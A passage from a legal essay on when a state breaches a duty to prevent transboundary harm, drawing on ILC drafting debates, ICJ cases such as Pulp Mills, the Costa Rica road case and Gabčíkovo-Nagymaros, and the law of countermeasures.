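The Commission's separate 2001 text on transboundary harm better supports the broad version, because the duty in its Article 3 extends to minimising the risk of harm.

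A risk exists before any harm occurs. Suppose a chemical plant has a 2% chance each year of poisoning a river in the next country, and a $1 million valve would reduce that to 0.1%. A state that refuses to require the valve has not minimised the risk, even if the river is never poisoned. The text covers a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, so it includes risks that will probably never lead to harm. The Commission's commentary explains that the state's conduct determines whether it has complied.

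Members disagreed about the consequences during drafting. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2643rd meeting* (2000), Alain Pellet, the French member, said that a state which did not fulfil its duties of prevention was "responsible, as opposed to liable". Responsibility here follows from breaking a rule, whereas liability is a duty to pay for harm, which may result from a lawful activity.

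China argued that a lack of due diligence without damage entails no liability, but that once damage occurs, state responsibility, civil liability or both might come into play. This argument impressed Husain Al-Baharna, a Bahraini member. Pellet could agree if China meant only that nobody has to pay before there is damage. But under China's argument, state responsibility also seems to begin only once damage occurs, which would be the event view applied to a duty of care.

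Ian Brownlie, the British member, warned against both comparisons. He said the text was about managing risk before any dispute arose, not about responsibility or liability. Raul Goco, from the Philippines, wanted to know what his government should do about the nuclear power plants at the southern tip of Taiwan, close to the north of his country, once the Commission adopted the text.

The final text partly answers questions like Goco's. It requires the authorities responsible for a hazardous activity to assess the risk, notify the states likely to be affected and consult them about precautions. These duties would be of little use to a neighbouring state if it could allege a breach only after an accident.

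The commentary's position is close to Pellet's, but it adds that a failure of prevention does not imply that the activity itself is prohibited, although the state may be responsible for the failure. In the plant example, the neighbour could demand the valve but could not, on this basis alone, demand that the plant close. The text never became a treaty, so its wording binds states only where it reflects customary law.

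### Uruguay's pulp mills

Two judgments of the International Court of Justice show how a state can break a duty before anyone proves harm. They also show that the Court used to be much less clear about the general duty to prevent harm.

Argentina and Uruguay share the River Uruguay under a 1975 treaty. A state that plans works that could affect the river must first inform a joint commission. The commission considers whether the plan might cause the other state significant damage. If it might, the planning state must notify the other state and negotiate over any objections. Uruguay issued environmental authorisations for two pulp mills, to the Spanish company ENCE in 2003 and to the Finnish company Botnia in 2005, without first informing the commission. Botnia's mill began operating in November 2007, but ENCE abandoned its site in 2006 without completing a mill.

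In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the Court held that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties in respect of both pulp mill projects, including one mill that never produced any pulp. Uruguay committed the breach over that mill when it issued the authorisation without having informed the joint commission, and later events could not undo the breach.

This refutes the cruder claim that a state cannot breach its duties to a neighbour through a project before the project operates. It does not refute the event view, since Ago excluded duties to take a specific step from that view.

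Argentina also argued that Uruguay had broken its substantive duties to prevent pollution and protect the river's ecology. The Court dismissed this claim because it found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence or that the Botnia mill's discharges had harmed the river. It also rejected the idea that a procedural breach automatically amounts to a substantive one.

The Court did not say whether carelessness alone would have been enough, because Argentina had proved neither carelessness nor harm. But it did examine Uruguay's care separately, for example by considering whether the mill used the best available techniques. It would not have needed to do this if the absence of proven harm had settled the matter.

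Argentina wanted Uruguay to dismantle the Botnia mill. The Court refused to order this and held that declaring the procedural breach was sufficient satisfaction. A state that relies on a procedural duty can thus establish a breach early, but may be unable to stop the project.

### Costa Rica's road

The Court went further in December 2015, because this time the duty to assess a project came from custom rather than a treaty between the parties. Costa Rica had begun building a road of almost 160 kilometres in 2010, about 108 of them along the San Juan River. The river belongs to Nicaragua, which complained that sediment from the works was washing into the water.

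The Court held that a state must first find out whether a planned activity carries a risk of significant transboundary harm. If it does, the state must carry out an environmental impact assessment before the work begins. The road carried such a risk because of its length, its closeness to the river and the protected wetlands nearby. Costa Rica argued that an emergency excused it from the assessment, but the Court disagreed, partly because the road would take years to finish. Costa Rica commissioned several studies after construction started, but the Court held that these came too late.

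The judges found unanimously that Costa Rica had violated its duty to assess the road's impact. In the same judgment, they held that Nicaragua did not have to assess its dredging of the river, because the dredging did not carry a comparable risk. A state's duty to make an assessment therefore depends on the risk beforehand, not on the harm that follows.

The Court, however, rejected Nicaragua's claim of a substantive breach. The road contributed at most 2% of the river's sediment, and the natural load varied a great deal from year to year, so Nicaragua had not proved significant harm.

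This looks like the event view. If carelessness were itself the breach of the substantive duty, the Court should have asked whether Costa Rica had built the road carelessly, even though the road had done no significant damage. There was some evidence that it had, since Nicaragua complained of poor construction on steep slopes. But Nicaragua had mainly argued that the road caused significant harm, so the Court may only have been answering that claim.

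Judge Joan Donoghue took the opposing conduct view in her separate opinion, ten years before the Court's climate opinion. She wrote that a state can be responsible for failing to exercise due diligence even if other states have suffered no material damage. If damage does follow, the duty the state has breached is still that of due diligence, but it also owes reparation for the damage.

Two other judges disagreed with each other about how the duty to assess relates to due diligence. Hisashi Owada regarded the assessment as one element of a state's effort to avoid harm. John Dugard, whom Costa Rica had chosen to sit in the case, regarded it as an independent duty. He warned that otherwise a state could argue at trial that, because nobody had proved any harm, it had no duty of due diligence when it planned the project.

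Dugard's argument fits the narrow version of the wording view, because a separate duty to assess has its own date of breach. But if Donoghue is right that a lack of due diligence is a breach even without harm, a state gains nothing by treating the assessment as part of due diligence, and Dugard's worry no longer applies.

### Treaties that forbid development

States can also avoid the dispute by prohibiting the dangerous project itself. Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. A party breaches the treaty as soon as it starts developing one, even if its scientists fail or its government later destroys everything they made. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but still ran a vast secret weapons programme, which was unlawful whether or not the weapons were ever used. Boris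 Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The scope of a duty depends heavily on its verb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from acting to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but does not mention development. A government that designed a bomb on paper might therefore argue that it had not yet manufactured anything. That argument would be much harder to make about a biological weapon, because the Biological Weapons Convention also bans development. States negotiating a treaty against building superintelligence would likewise have to choose whether to ban development.

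Article IV of the biological treaty also covers private laboratories, since it requires each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent development on its territory. If this is a duty to prevent a given event, the event is the development of the weapon, not its release. A state that carelessly let a private laboratory develop one would therefore be in breach even on the event view. On the broad version of the wording view, it might be in breach even earlier, for example if it never passed a law against such work.

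### The moment of breach for each wording

The table shows the point at which a state breaches each of five kinds of duty, according to the broad version of the wording view, assuming the state knows or should know about any relevant danger.

| What the duty requires | Example | Moment of breach |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent an event | Genocide Convention, Article I | When the event begins, if the state failed to take due care |
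| Take appropriate steps | Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, Article 22 | When the state fails to take the steps that the danger calls for |
| Minimise a risk | 2001 prevention articles, Article 3 | When the state leaves in place a risk that appropriate measures would have reduced |
| Assess and notify | 1975 treaty on the River Uruguay; customary duty to assess | When the state authorises or begins the project without the required step |
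| Never develop | Biological Weapons Convention, Article I | When the state begins development |

Ago would change only the two rows on appropriate steps and risk. He placed the protection of embassies within his article, so in his view the breach would occur when the attack did. He would probably have treated a general duty to minimise a risk the same way if its direct object was to prevent the harm, but his test would put the duty outside the article if its direct object was the risk itself. The narrow version therefore leaves some doubt about the duties that matter most for dangerous technology.

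### Does the view reconcile the Court's two statements?

The wording view seems at first to explain why the Court required genocide to have occurred before it would find a breach in 2007, but did not require environmental harm to have occurred in 2025. In the Genocide Convention, states "undertake to prevent" genocide, which names an event but no measures. The environmental duty, as the Court put it in *Pulp Mills*, describes the effort a state must make, which is to use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage.

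However, the Court did not read the Genocide Convention so literally. In 2007 it interpreted the duty as requiring states to use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide, which is almost the same formula as in *Pulp Mills*. If carelessness breaches the duty to protect a river, the wording does not explain why it would not also breach the duty to prevent genocide.

This view is also hard to apply to the environmental duty, which is customary and so has no authoritative text. Courts have variously said that states must prevent harm, must not knowingly allow it, and must use all available means to avoid it. Lawyers who disagree about whether a breach requires the harm to occur can each find a phrase that supports them.

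Even where a duty is written down, its exact words can be a poor guide to what states wanted. The Convention against Torture requires each party to take effective measures to prevent torture. On a strict reading, a state with no such measures would be in breach before anyone was tortured, but a state that ignored a looming genocide would not be in breach until the killing began. Governments are unlikely to have wanted the breach to come later for the worse crime.

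The view is more convincing if a duty's purpose and context count as well as its wording, as they normally do when lawyers interpret treaties. A government can license and inspect a factory on its own territory, but it may have only some influence over a militia abroad, and the danger of genocide may be much harder to judge. This is a plausible reason to wait until the event occurs before finding a breach in the case of genocide, but not in the case of the factory. The Court said in 2007 that duties of prevention vary with the nature of the acts to be prevented as well as with the wording of each treaty.

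But this makes the answer harder to predict. Two governments can agree on what every word of a treaty means, yet disagree about whether, given the treaty's purpose, a breach requires the event to happen. Rosenstock's logic and common sense may be enough for a court with months to consider the point, but they do little to restrain a government that wants to accuse its rival of a breach.

### What would be left for Article 14(3)?

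If every duty to take care falls outside Article 14(3), the paragraph applies to few duties, even though the Court called it a general rule. It would still cover a duty to prevent particular discharges, a duty to stop the publication of certain information, and the duty to prevent genocide as the Court understood it in 2007. A few treaties might also impose an absolute duty to prevent something, as Ago thought possible.

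But a general rule can still apply to few cases. Crawford said in 1999 that most duties of prevention were obligations of means, which already implied that fairly few were of any other kind. And if Article 14(3) is mainly about duration, it remains useful whenever an event continues, as the fumes did in *Trail Smelter*.

The Commission's own commentary is a more serious problem for the broad version. In explaining Article 14(3), the Commission describes duties of prevention as usually best-efforts duties. If best-efforts duties fall outside the paragraph, the Commission illustrated the rule with duties the rule does not cover. Similarly, in 2007 the Court classified the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct and then applied Article 14(3) to it. A supporter of the broad version has to argue either that the Commission and the Court were both mistaken, or that the words "occurs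 when the event occurs" do not exclude an earlier breach of a related duty.

The idea of a related duty is probably the most useful part of the wording view. In the earlier hypothetical of the uninspected plant, the breach of the treaty may well date, under Article 14(3), to June 2029, when the toxic cloud crosses the border. But the host state also has a customary duty to take care, and it may have promised to inspect the plant or to notify its neighbour of the danger. It can break any of these duties in 2028, so the neighbour does not have to prove that the host state broke the treaty's duty to prevent releases before the cloud arrived.

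## When preparation ends and the event begins

Even on the event view, the date of breach depends on which event the state had to prevent. In the earlier hypothetical of the uninspected plant, the treaty obliges the host state to prevent toxic releases across its border, so the event is the cloud's crossing in June 2029. If the treaty had obliged the host to prevent explosions at the plant, an explosion in April that harmed nobody outside the plant would have been enough for a breach. If it had covered only damage to foreign crops, there would have been no breach until the autumn. A supporter of the event view can therefore accept that an unfinished project is already unlawful, provided the event the state had to prevent happens before the project is finished.

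### The ambassador who escapes

According to the International Law Commission's records, on 10 May 1978 Paul Reuter used his example of the ambassador who escapes an attack to argue that Ago had brought damage back into the law. Ago replied the next day that the attack itself was the event. He said lawyers had developed the idea that responsibility requires damage by looking at duties to prevent events. Because such events usually injure someone, he explained, judges and writers began to say "damage" when they meant the event, even if nobody was hurt.

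He gave the same answer about demonstrations outside an embassy, where a host that failed to take the necessary precautions is responsible even if the demonstrators break nothing. Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations supports this view because it covers disturbances of a mission's peace and affronts to its dignity as well as intrusion and damage. A crowd that besieges the gate on Monday has probably already disturbed the embassy's peace, even if it does not force its way in until Thursday.

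But Ago's answer leaves open when an attack begins. Suppose an assassin rents a room opposite the ambassador's house on Monday and buys a rifle on Tuesday. On Wednesday he aims at the ambassador and pulls the trigger, but the rifle jams. Most people would say he attacked the ambassador on Wednesday, not Monday. If he had fallen ill on Tuesday night, there would only have been a plot. The host state was equally negligent in both cases, but on the event view it breaches its duty only if the assassin gets as far as an attack.

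### The event that reveals the failure

Christopher Pinto, a Sri Lankan member of the Commission, noticed a different problem. In Ago's draft, a state had a duty to prevent "a given event" and breached it if "the event in question" occurred. Pinto thought these might be different things, because the first is what the state has to prevent and the second, which might be only part of the first, is what shows that it has failed.

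Suppose a state must prevent its reservoir from flooding a valley in the next country. On Friday water starts to seep through a crack in the dam, which shows that the state has neglected it. On Sunday the dam collapses and the valley floods. If the breach dates from the event that reveals the neglect, the neighbour can allege a breach on Friday, while there may still be time to lower the water.

In Pinto's own example, a state promises another state not to nationalise businesses owned by the other's nationals, but then passes a general law permitting nationalisation. Pinto suggested that the state might already be responsible, even before it takes over any business, because the law puts the businesses in some jeopardy. One could add that the law does immediate harm, since a buyer will pay less for a factory that the government may seize. But the state promised not to nationalise, and it may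 never use its new power.

The final text is hard to reconcile with Pinto's distinction. Under Article 14(3), the breach of a duty to prevent "a given event" occurs when "the event" occurs, and the two phrases most naturally refer to the same event. A near miss is therefore normally evidence of carelessness rather than the breach, unless the primary rule also covers near misses.

### The dam on the Danube

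The closest precedent for an unfinished project is the dam dispute in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams, locks and power stations on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. They were to share the costs and electricity equally and run the works as a single system. They planned a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and a 158-megawatt one at Nagymaros in Hungary.

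After intense criticism at home, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. This left Czechoslovakia with an expensive power station and no way to run it as planned. A firm in Bratislava drew up seven alternatives, and only one, Variant C, could go ahead without Hungary's cooperation. Under this plan, Czechoslovakia would dam the Danube at Čunovo, where it owned both banks, and divert the water into the canal that fed Gabčíkovo.

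Hungary protested in July 1991 that the preparations were contrary to the 1977 treaty. Czechoslovakia began building in November. In February 1992 Hungary's prime minister called the coming diversion "a serious breach of international law". Czechoslovakia repeatedly refused to suspend the work. In April the Czechoslovak prime minister wrote that the two states still had time to settle the matter before the damming, which he expected by the end of October.

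On 19 May 1992, Hungary gave notice that it was terminating the treaty with effect from 25 May, without waiting for Czechoslovakia to divert the Danube. Czechoslovakia started closing the riverbed on 23 October and directed 80 to 90% of the river's water into the canal.

Hungary accused Czechoslovakia of breaking the law more than a year before the diversion, which shows that governments with a strong reason to object do not always wait for the event. Its protests do not contradict Ago's claim that no state had ever alleged a breach of a duty to prevent before the event, because Hungary was complaining about deliberate construction rather than negligence.

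#### What the Court decided

In their agreement to go to court, the two sides asked separately whether Czechoslovakia was entitled to proceed to Variant C in November 1991 and whether it was entitled to put it into operation from October 1992. The Court held that Czechoslovakia was entitled to proceed to Variant C but not to put it into operation.

In paragraph 79 the Court gave two reasons why the construction was lawful. First, Czechoslovakia had built only on its own territory and could still have abandoned the works if the two states had reached an agreement, so the building did not "predetermine the final decision". Second, Czechoslovakia had not applied Variant C until it dammed the river. The Court compared this to domestic law, where preparatory steps often precede an offence but are not the offence itself.

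Hungary's termination was therefore premature. In paragraph 108 the Court said that Czechoslovakia had not yet breached the treaty in May 1992, so Hungary had no breach to rely on. In paragraph 109 it added that Czechoslovakia's acts had not injured Hungary either when Hungary gave notice or when the notice took effect.

Hungary would have lost on termination even without the distinction between building and diverting. The Court held in paragraph 110 that Hungary had prejudiced its right to terminate by its own earlier breach, which had led Czechoslovakia to adopt Variant C. The distinction did, however, decide the question about November 1991.

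#### Only four judges accepted both findings

The Court found the construction lawful by nine votes to six and the operation unlawful by ten votes to five. Only four of the fifteen judges voted for both findings. Five thought that Czechoslovakia had acted lawfully throughout, and six thought that it had acted unlawfully from November 1991. Most of the judges who thought the operation unlawful therefore thought the construction unlawful too.

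Ranjeva (1997), in *Opinion dissidente de M. Ranjeva*, argued that public works are built to be operated, so it is illogical to call the building lawful and the operation unlawful. He also thought the distinction artificial when each side was using its conduct to pressure the other in negotiations. Judge Fleischhauer, in a dissent published by the International Court of Justice (1997), called the majority's reasoning erroneous because Czechoslovakia was not free to proceed to Variant C in 1991. Oda (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda*, also could not accept that the building was lawful but the operation unlawful, but he voted against the finding that the operation was unlawful.

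The majority has a good answer to Ranjeva. Something can be lawful to build and unlawful to use in a particular way, and the dam at Čunovo had a lawful use, which was joint operation with Hungary. The Court said that the two states should now operate it jointly, and that Variant C could then become part of the treaty system.

But the same part of the judgment shows how much construction had affected the outcome. The Court refused to order demolition of the works at Čunovo because by 1997 the power station had been running for nearly five years and the existing structures could serve the treaty's purposes. Czechoslovakia may have been free to abandon the project in early 1992, but each month of building made it less likely to do so. The Court did not consider that likelihood, only whether Czechoslovakia could have stopped.

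Despite the divided vote, the Court's distinction has become part of the general law of responsibility. The Commission adopted it in its 2001 commentary on Article 14, but said that where preparation ends depends on the facts and the primary rule, and cannot be settled in advance by a formula.

### Projects that are dangerous before they are finished

An unfinished dam beside a river cannot divert a neighbouring state's water. Hungary's loss depended on a final step that Czechoslovakia controlled, and until it took that step, Czechoslovakia could change its mind without having deprived Hungary of anything.

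Some projects, however, can cause harm before they are finished. A laboratory that grows a deadly virus to develop a vaccine may leak the virus years before it has a vaccine, and a company may lose control of an AI system while still training it. The government may be free to cancel such a project on any day, but that freedom protects a neighbour only if the harm depends on the government's final decision to go ahead, and here the harm can happen earlier. The Court's first reason in paragraph 79 is therefore much less convincing for these projects.

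On the event view, the host state is not in breach until the virus escapes, so the laboratory is not yet unlawful. On the conduct view, carelessness is already a breach rather than preparation for one. *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* does not help to choose between these views, because the wrong in that case was a state's own act of diverting a river. The Court therefore had no reason to consider the rule on failures to prevent that became Article 14(3).

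The Court also said little about environmental duties during construction. Herczegh (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Herczegh*, complained that the Court had stressed the duty to respect other states' environment but had not properly applied that duty to the construction and operation of the original project. If the Danube dispute arose today, Hungary could rely on the Costa Rica road case and ask whether Czechoslovakia had assessed Variant C before construction began in November 1991. Failure to do so could be a breach from the first day of construction, although the construction itself would still only be preparation for the diversion.

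Even in the Danube case, the line between preparation and breach was not perfectly clear. By 22 October 1992 Czechoslovakia had reinforced the riverbed and narrowed the main channel, but it did not start to close the river until the next day. The Court referred to the damming in one paragraph and to the diversion of the water in another, and dated the breach only to that month. The exact day did not affect the outcome, but it could matter a great deal if a neighbour wanted to act against a project just before its most dangerous stage.

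### Rules that move the event earlier

States can avoid some of this uncertainty by making an earlier step wrongful in its own right. The United Nations Charter, for example, prohibits threats of force as well as the use of force. A state that makes an unlawful threat has therefore breached the Charter even if it never uses force.

The Genocide Convention goes further, because Article III covers not only genocide but also conspiracy to commit it, direct and public incitement to commit it, attempted genocide and complicity. Conspiracy is complete once people agree on the plan, and incitement does not require anyone to act on it. An attempt requires someone to have started carrying out the crime.

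Suppose a government finances a foreign militia, has known since January that it may commit genocide, and does nothing. In March the militia's commanders secretly agree to destroy a minority. In May their radio station tells listeners to kill its members. In June armed men set out for a village with orders to kill everyone there, but a flood stops them. The killing starts in July. Under paragraph 431 of the 2007 genocide judgment, the government breaches its duty to prevent when someone begins any of the acts in Article III, so the breach dates from March. It would date from July if only the killing counted. Even under Article III, there is no breach in January or February, although the government already knows of the risk.

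The earlier date may not help other states much at the time. People outside the militia might not learn about the March agreement until a trial years later. A neighbouring state could prove the breach more easily in May, because it could record the radio broadcasts.

These triggers also depend on intention. People cannot conspire to commit genocide or attempt it without meaning to destroy a group. The director of a careless laboratory does not intend an epidemic and so cannot attempt one, however great the danger. The ILC Articles contain no general rule on attempts that could fill this gap. A treaty on accidents would need an early trigger that does not depend on intention, such as operating a laboratory without sealed rooms or storing more than a set amount of a toxic gas.

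### Whether a risk can be the event

A more ambitious argument is that creating a serious risk is itself an event. When a company fills a tank with poisonous gas beside a border, the people on the other side become less safe. If the host state's duty is to prevent such dangers, it may be in breach even on the event view.

Creating a risk can itself be the event if a rule directly prohibits that risk. A treaty might forbid either party to let anyone keep more than ten tonnes of a hazardous gas within twenty kilometres of the border. If a host state carelessly lets a company store eleven tonnes there, the storage is the event, whether or not the tank ever leaks. Inspectors can check whether the limit has been exceeded, so the neighbouring state does not have to prove how likely a leak is.

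Treating an increase in risk as the event is much less convincing if the duty is simply to prevent harm. Almost any lack of care increases a risk to some extent. If every increase counted as the event, the event requirement would exclude almost nothing, and the event view would be practically the same as the conduct view. Ago distinguished the attack on an ambassador from the ambassador's injury, but he did not treat the ambassador's lack of protection as an attack. The conduct view better supports the claim that leaving the ambassador unprotected should be enough for a breach.

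Pinto's nationalisation example shows the difficulty of telling preparation from the event. A law that lets a government seize foreign factories creates a risk for their owners. Under the Court's later reasoning on the Danube, however, the law looks preparatory, because the government can repeal it or leave it unused. A state that had promised not to pass such a law would breach that promise on the day it adopted the law, but adoption would not clearly breach a promise not to nationalise.

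### Announcing a breach in advance

In some legal systems, a person can break a contract before performance is due by refusing in advance to perform it, which lawyers call anticipatory breach. In *Hochster v. De la Tour* (1853), a man had hired a courier for a tour starting in June but told him in May that he would not be needed. The English court let the courier sue without waiting for June.

Treaty law has a similar rule. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can terminate or suspend a treaty in response to a material breach by the other party, and repudiating the treaty without legal grounds counts as a material breach. A state can repudiate a treaty before it has failed to do anything the treaty requires.

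Hungary argued that the planning, construction and operation of Variant C was a material breach, and separately that both states had repudiated the treaty by their conduct. The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It thought allowing one state to set aside a treaty because both had broken it would have disturbing implications for treaties generally. It did not specifically consider whether Czechoslovakia had repudiated the treaty in advance by announcing the diversion.

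The facts did not support that argument well. Czechoslovakia always maintained that the treaty was in force. In January 1992 it said it was ready to stop work on Variant C if a joint committee of experts and a test of the Gabčíkovo section confirmed that the ecological harm exceeded the benefits. The offer was conditional, and Hungary had reason to distrust a test that required operating part of the system first, but Czechoslovakia had not flatly refused to perform the treaty.

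Anticipatory breach would rarely help a neighbouring state worried about a dangerous project. A careless government usually insists that its precautions are adequate, so there is no refusal to point to. Terminating the treaty is also a poor remedy, because the neighbour would give up the promise it wants the host to keep. And if the duty to prevent harm comes from customary law, there is no treaty to terminate.

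The idea might have some use where a government openly rejects its duty. Suppose a government announces in October that it will dismiss all its plant inspectors on 1 January and that it no longer considers itself bound by a treaty on toxic releases. A neighbouring state could treat the announcement as a repudiation at once. But Article 60 concerns whether the treaty can be terminated or suspended, so it would not by itself show that the government had already breached its duty to prevent a release.

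### Evidence that would fix the line

A judgment about a near miss would help show what counts as the event. Suppose a treaty requires each party to prevent the escape of dangerous viruses, and a virus gets out of a sealed room but not out of the building. If a neighbouring state sued, the court would have to decide whether this was an escape or only a sign that one could happen. The answer might not apply to a treaty with different wording, so governments would do better to define an escape in the treaty itself, for example as any loss of containment, whether or not anyone is exposed.

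It is harder to define where preparation ends and the wrongful act begins, because that depends partly on whether the state can still stop. A court could examine whether the government has the legal power to halt the project, whether the operators have tested their shutdown procedures, and the results of any tests. If a laboratory has failed three of its last five containment tests, the government's freedom to cancel the project next month is weak evidence that the project is safe today.

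Diplomatic exchanges would also help show what states think the law is. When a neighbour alleges a breach during construction, the host may answer that nothing has happened yet, which supports the event view. If it defends its precautions as adequate, it may be accepting that inadequate ones would already be unlawful, or it may only be trying to reassure its neighbour. Consistent answers from many governments would be better evidence than the silence Ago relied on.

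## What depends on the date of breach

In the earlier hypothetical of the uninspected plant, the date of breach determines what the neighbour may do between March 2028, when inspections stop, and the toxic cloud of June 2029. If the host is already in breach, the neighbour can demand inspections as a remedy and can break some of its obligations to the host to get them. If the host is not yet in breach, the neighbour must meet all its obligations to the host, however much it knows about the plant.

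### Cessation and reparation

Under Article 30 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state must cease a continuing wrongful act and, if circumstances require, offer assurances and guarantees that it will not repeat the act. When the wrong is an omission, ceasing it means doing what the state left undone, so the host would have to send the inspectors back. The neighbour must give notice of its claim and may specify the conduct it wants. The 2025 climate opinion confirmed that the duty to cease does not depend on harm.

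Cessation adds less than it seems to, because the host already had to take care of the plant before anyone called its neglect a breach. But once the neglect counts as a breach, a court with jurisdiction could order the host to comply, and the neighbour could apply pressure without going to court.

The date of breach does not affect compensation for the lost harvest, but it might affect compensation for precautions. Suppose the neighbour spends $3 million on sirens and gas masks in 2028. On the conduct view, the neighbour could at least argue that the host's breach caused this expense. On the event view, it spent the money before any breach occurred.

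### How countermeasures work

A countermeasure breaks an obligation that the injured state owes to the responsible state, but it is excused because the responsible state committed a wrong first. In *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures*, Deeks gives the example of a state that wrongly denies its treaty partner the right to run air services. The partner may deny that state the same right while the violation lasts.

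An injured state may respond by suspending a different kind of obligation from the one breached. The Commission notes in its commentary, in a copy published by ILSA, that the injured state may already have performed its own corresponding obligation, leaving it nothing similar to withhold. For example, a neighbour that has inspected all its own plants could suspend a payment it owes the host.

Countermeasures remain among the most controversial parts of the ILC Articles, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024). Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, reports that some developing countries opposed them in the 1990s and early 2000s as archaic and biased towards powerful states. Most of the governments that commented still accepted that customary international law allows them. There is less agreement on the conditions for using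 them. The United States told the Commission that, beyond necessity and proportionality, the conditions were "far from clear".

A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has already committed an internationally wrongful act, and the purpose must be to make that state comply, not to punish it. Once the host has resumed inspections and made any reparation it owes, the neighbour must end its countermeasures.

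Dias argues that inducing compliance can include direct action, such as remotely disabling the computers behind a cyberattack. This is a broad reading of "induce", but a sensible one where disabling the computers ends the wrong. It fits the plant less well, because the host owes inspections and a neighbour's remote shutdown is not an inspection.

Countermeasures must also be aimed at the responsible state. If a private company runs the plant and the host's only wrong is poor supervision, the neighbour has a claim against the host, not the company. The neighbour may suspend trade obligations it owes the host even if the company loses customers as a result, because such incidental losses do not make the measure unlawful.

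Before taking countermeasures, the neighbour must call on the host to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. Article 52 lets it skip the announcement and the offer when it urgently needs to preserve its rights, for example by freezing assets that the host could otherwise withdraw. The article's wording still requires the call to comply. Britain, France and the Netherlands have said that a state need not always give notice before a countermeasure in cyberspace, where a warning can expose secret capabilities or let the target prepare. A neighbour worried about a chemical plant has less reason to act without notice.

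A measure's effects should be reversible as far as possible. If two measures would work and only one can be undone, the state must choose that one. Suspending a payment is easy to undo, but wiping the host's tax records is not.

A countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking account of the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. The International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was not a lawful countermeasure because it was disproportionate, even as a response to Hungary's earlier breach. Deeks suggests that the diversion was probably also unlawful because it was not reversible, but acknowledges that the Court did not decide this.

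Whatever the other side has done, a state taking countermeasures may not threaten or use force, violate fundamental human rights or the inviolability of diplomats, or ignore a dispute settlement procedure that binds both sides. Bombing the plant would therefore not be a lawful countermeasure even if everyone agreed that the host was in breach.

### Which states may take them

Under Article 49, only an injured state may take countermeasures, but a state can be injured without having suffered damage. If the host owed the duty to the neighbour individually, for example under a treaty between the two, the breach itself makes the neighbour an injured state.

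A state has more difficulty qualifying as injured when the duty is owed to all states, as the customary duty to prevent environmental harm is. Under Article 42, it is then injured only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of every state to which the duty is owed. The country downwind of the plant could reasonably argue that the missing inspections specially affect it, but a rival on another continent could hardly do so. If a project endangers all states about equally, it may not specially affect any of them before the disaster, so under this test there might be no state with a clear right to act against the gravest dangers.

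Uninjured states may still demand cessation, and Article 54 leaves open whether they can do more. Dias finds insufficient evidence that they have a right to take countermeasures in the general interest, though support has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Governments disagree on the related question of whether other states may help a victim state by taking their own countermeasures. Estonia endorsed such countermeasures in cyberspace in 2019 and France rejected them. New Zealand, in a position published by the Cyber Policy Portal, is open to victim states asking for such help in limited circumstances.

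### The risk of being wrong

A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. Dias explains that the Commission requires the earlier wrongful act to have actually occurred, so a reasonable belief that it did is not enough. If the state is mistaken, its countermeasures may themselves be wrongful. Good faith might reduce its responsibility but would not remove it.

The neighbour could be mistaken about the facts. It may learn too late that another ministry had been inspecting the plant. International law has never set how much evidence a state needs before it acts, so the neighbour cannot protect itself by meeting a known standard of proof.

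The neighbour could also be mistaken about the law if it relies on the wrong view of Article 14(3). Suppose it has every fact right and freezes the host's assets in the autumn of 2028, relying on the conduct view. If a tribunal later adopts the event view, there was no breach in 2028, so the neighbour was the first to break the law and the host could lawfully have retaliated. Hungary made a similar mistake when it terminated the Danube treaty before Czechoslovakia had diverted the river.

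A cautious legal adviser would probably tell the neighbour to look for a breach that does not depend on the disputed point, such as a missed notification or an authorisation given without the required assessment. A less cautious government may notice that no court has jurisdiction over it. A powerful state in that position faces little risk of a later ruling, so its main reasons to follow the rule are its own reputation and the prospect of retaliation.

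### A disaster that happens only once

On the event view, countermeasures work fairly well against repeated or continuing harm. After the first month of fumes from a smelter, the neighbouring state can use countermeasures to press the host state to stop further fumes. A series of separate incidents may also be enough. Dias notes that closely connected cyber operations by the same state can form a single continuing wrong, so the victim may respond before the next one.

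But suppose the danger is a single explosion that would destroy the plant and kill everyone in the valley below. The neighbour may not take countermeasures before the explosion, because there is no breach yet. Afterwards, there is nothing left to stop and the host government cannot bring back the dead, so countermeasures could only help the neighbour obtain money or an apology. If the disaster destroyed the neighbour or the host government, countermeasures could not achieve that either.

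A supporter of the event view could reply that the prospect of later countermeasures deters neglect. Deeks makes this point about countermeasures in general, and it has some force where a government fears lost trade more than an accident abroad. It has very little force where the accident would also devastate the host's own population, because a government that is not deterred by that danger is unlikely to be deterred by frozen assets.

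### Acting before the wrong

One solution would be to allow anticipatory countermeasures, which a state takes against a wrongful act that has not yet happened. Most of the arguments for them come from writing on cyber operations. An attack on a computer network can be over in seconds, and the target state may need to be inside the attacker's systems already to stop it. Deeks reports that some commentators therefore favour allowing limited anticipatory measures to stop an impending illegal act. They can draw on the law of self-defence, where states generally accept that a country may respond to an imminent armed attack before it begins. If a state may use force to prevent an armed attack, it would be odd to forbid it from briefly interrupting a server to prevent a lesser wrong.

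Deeks adds that states may be unwilling to let an adversary complete an unlawful operation just so they can justify a late response. As of 2020, however, no state had openly claimed a right to act first. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study of international law in cyberspace, rejected the idea because countermeasures respond to a wrong. Dias took the same position in 2024.

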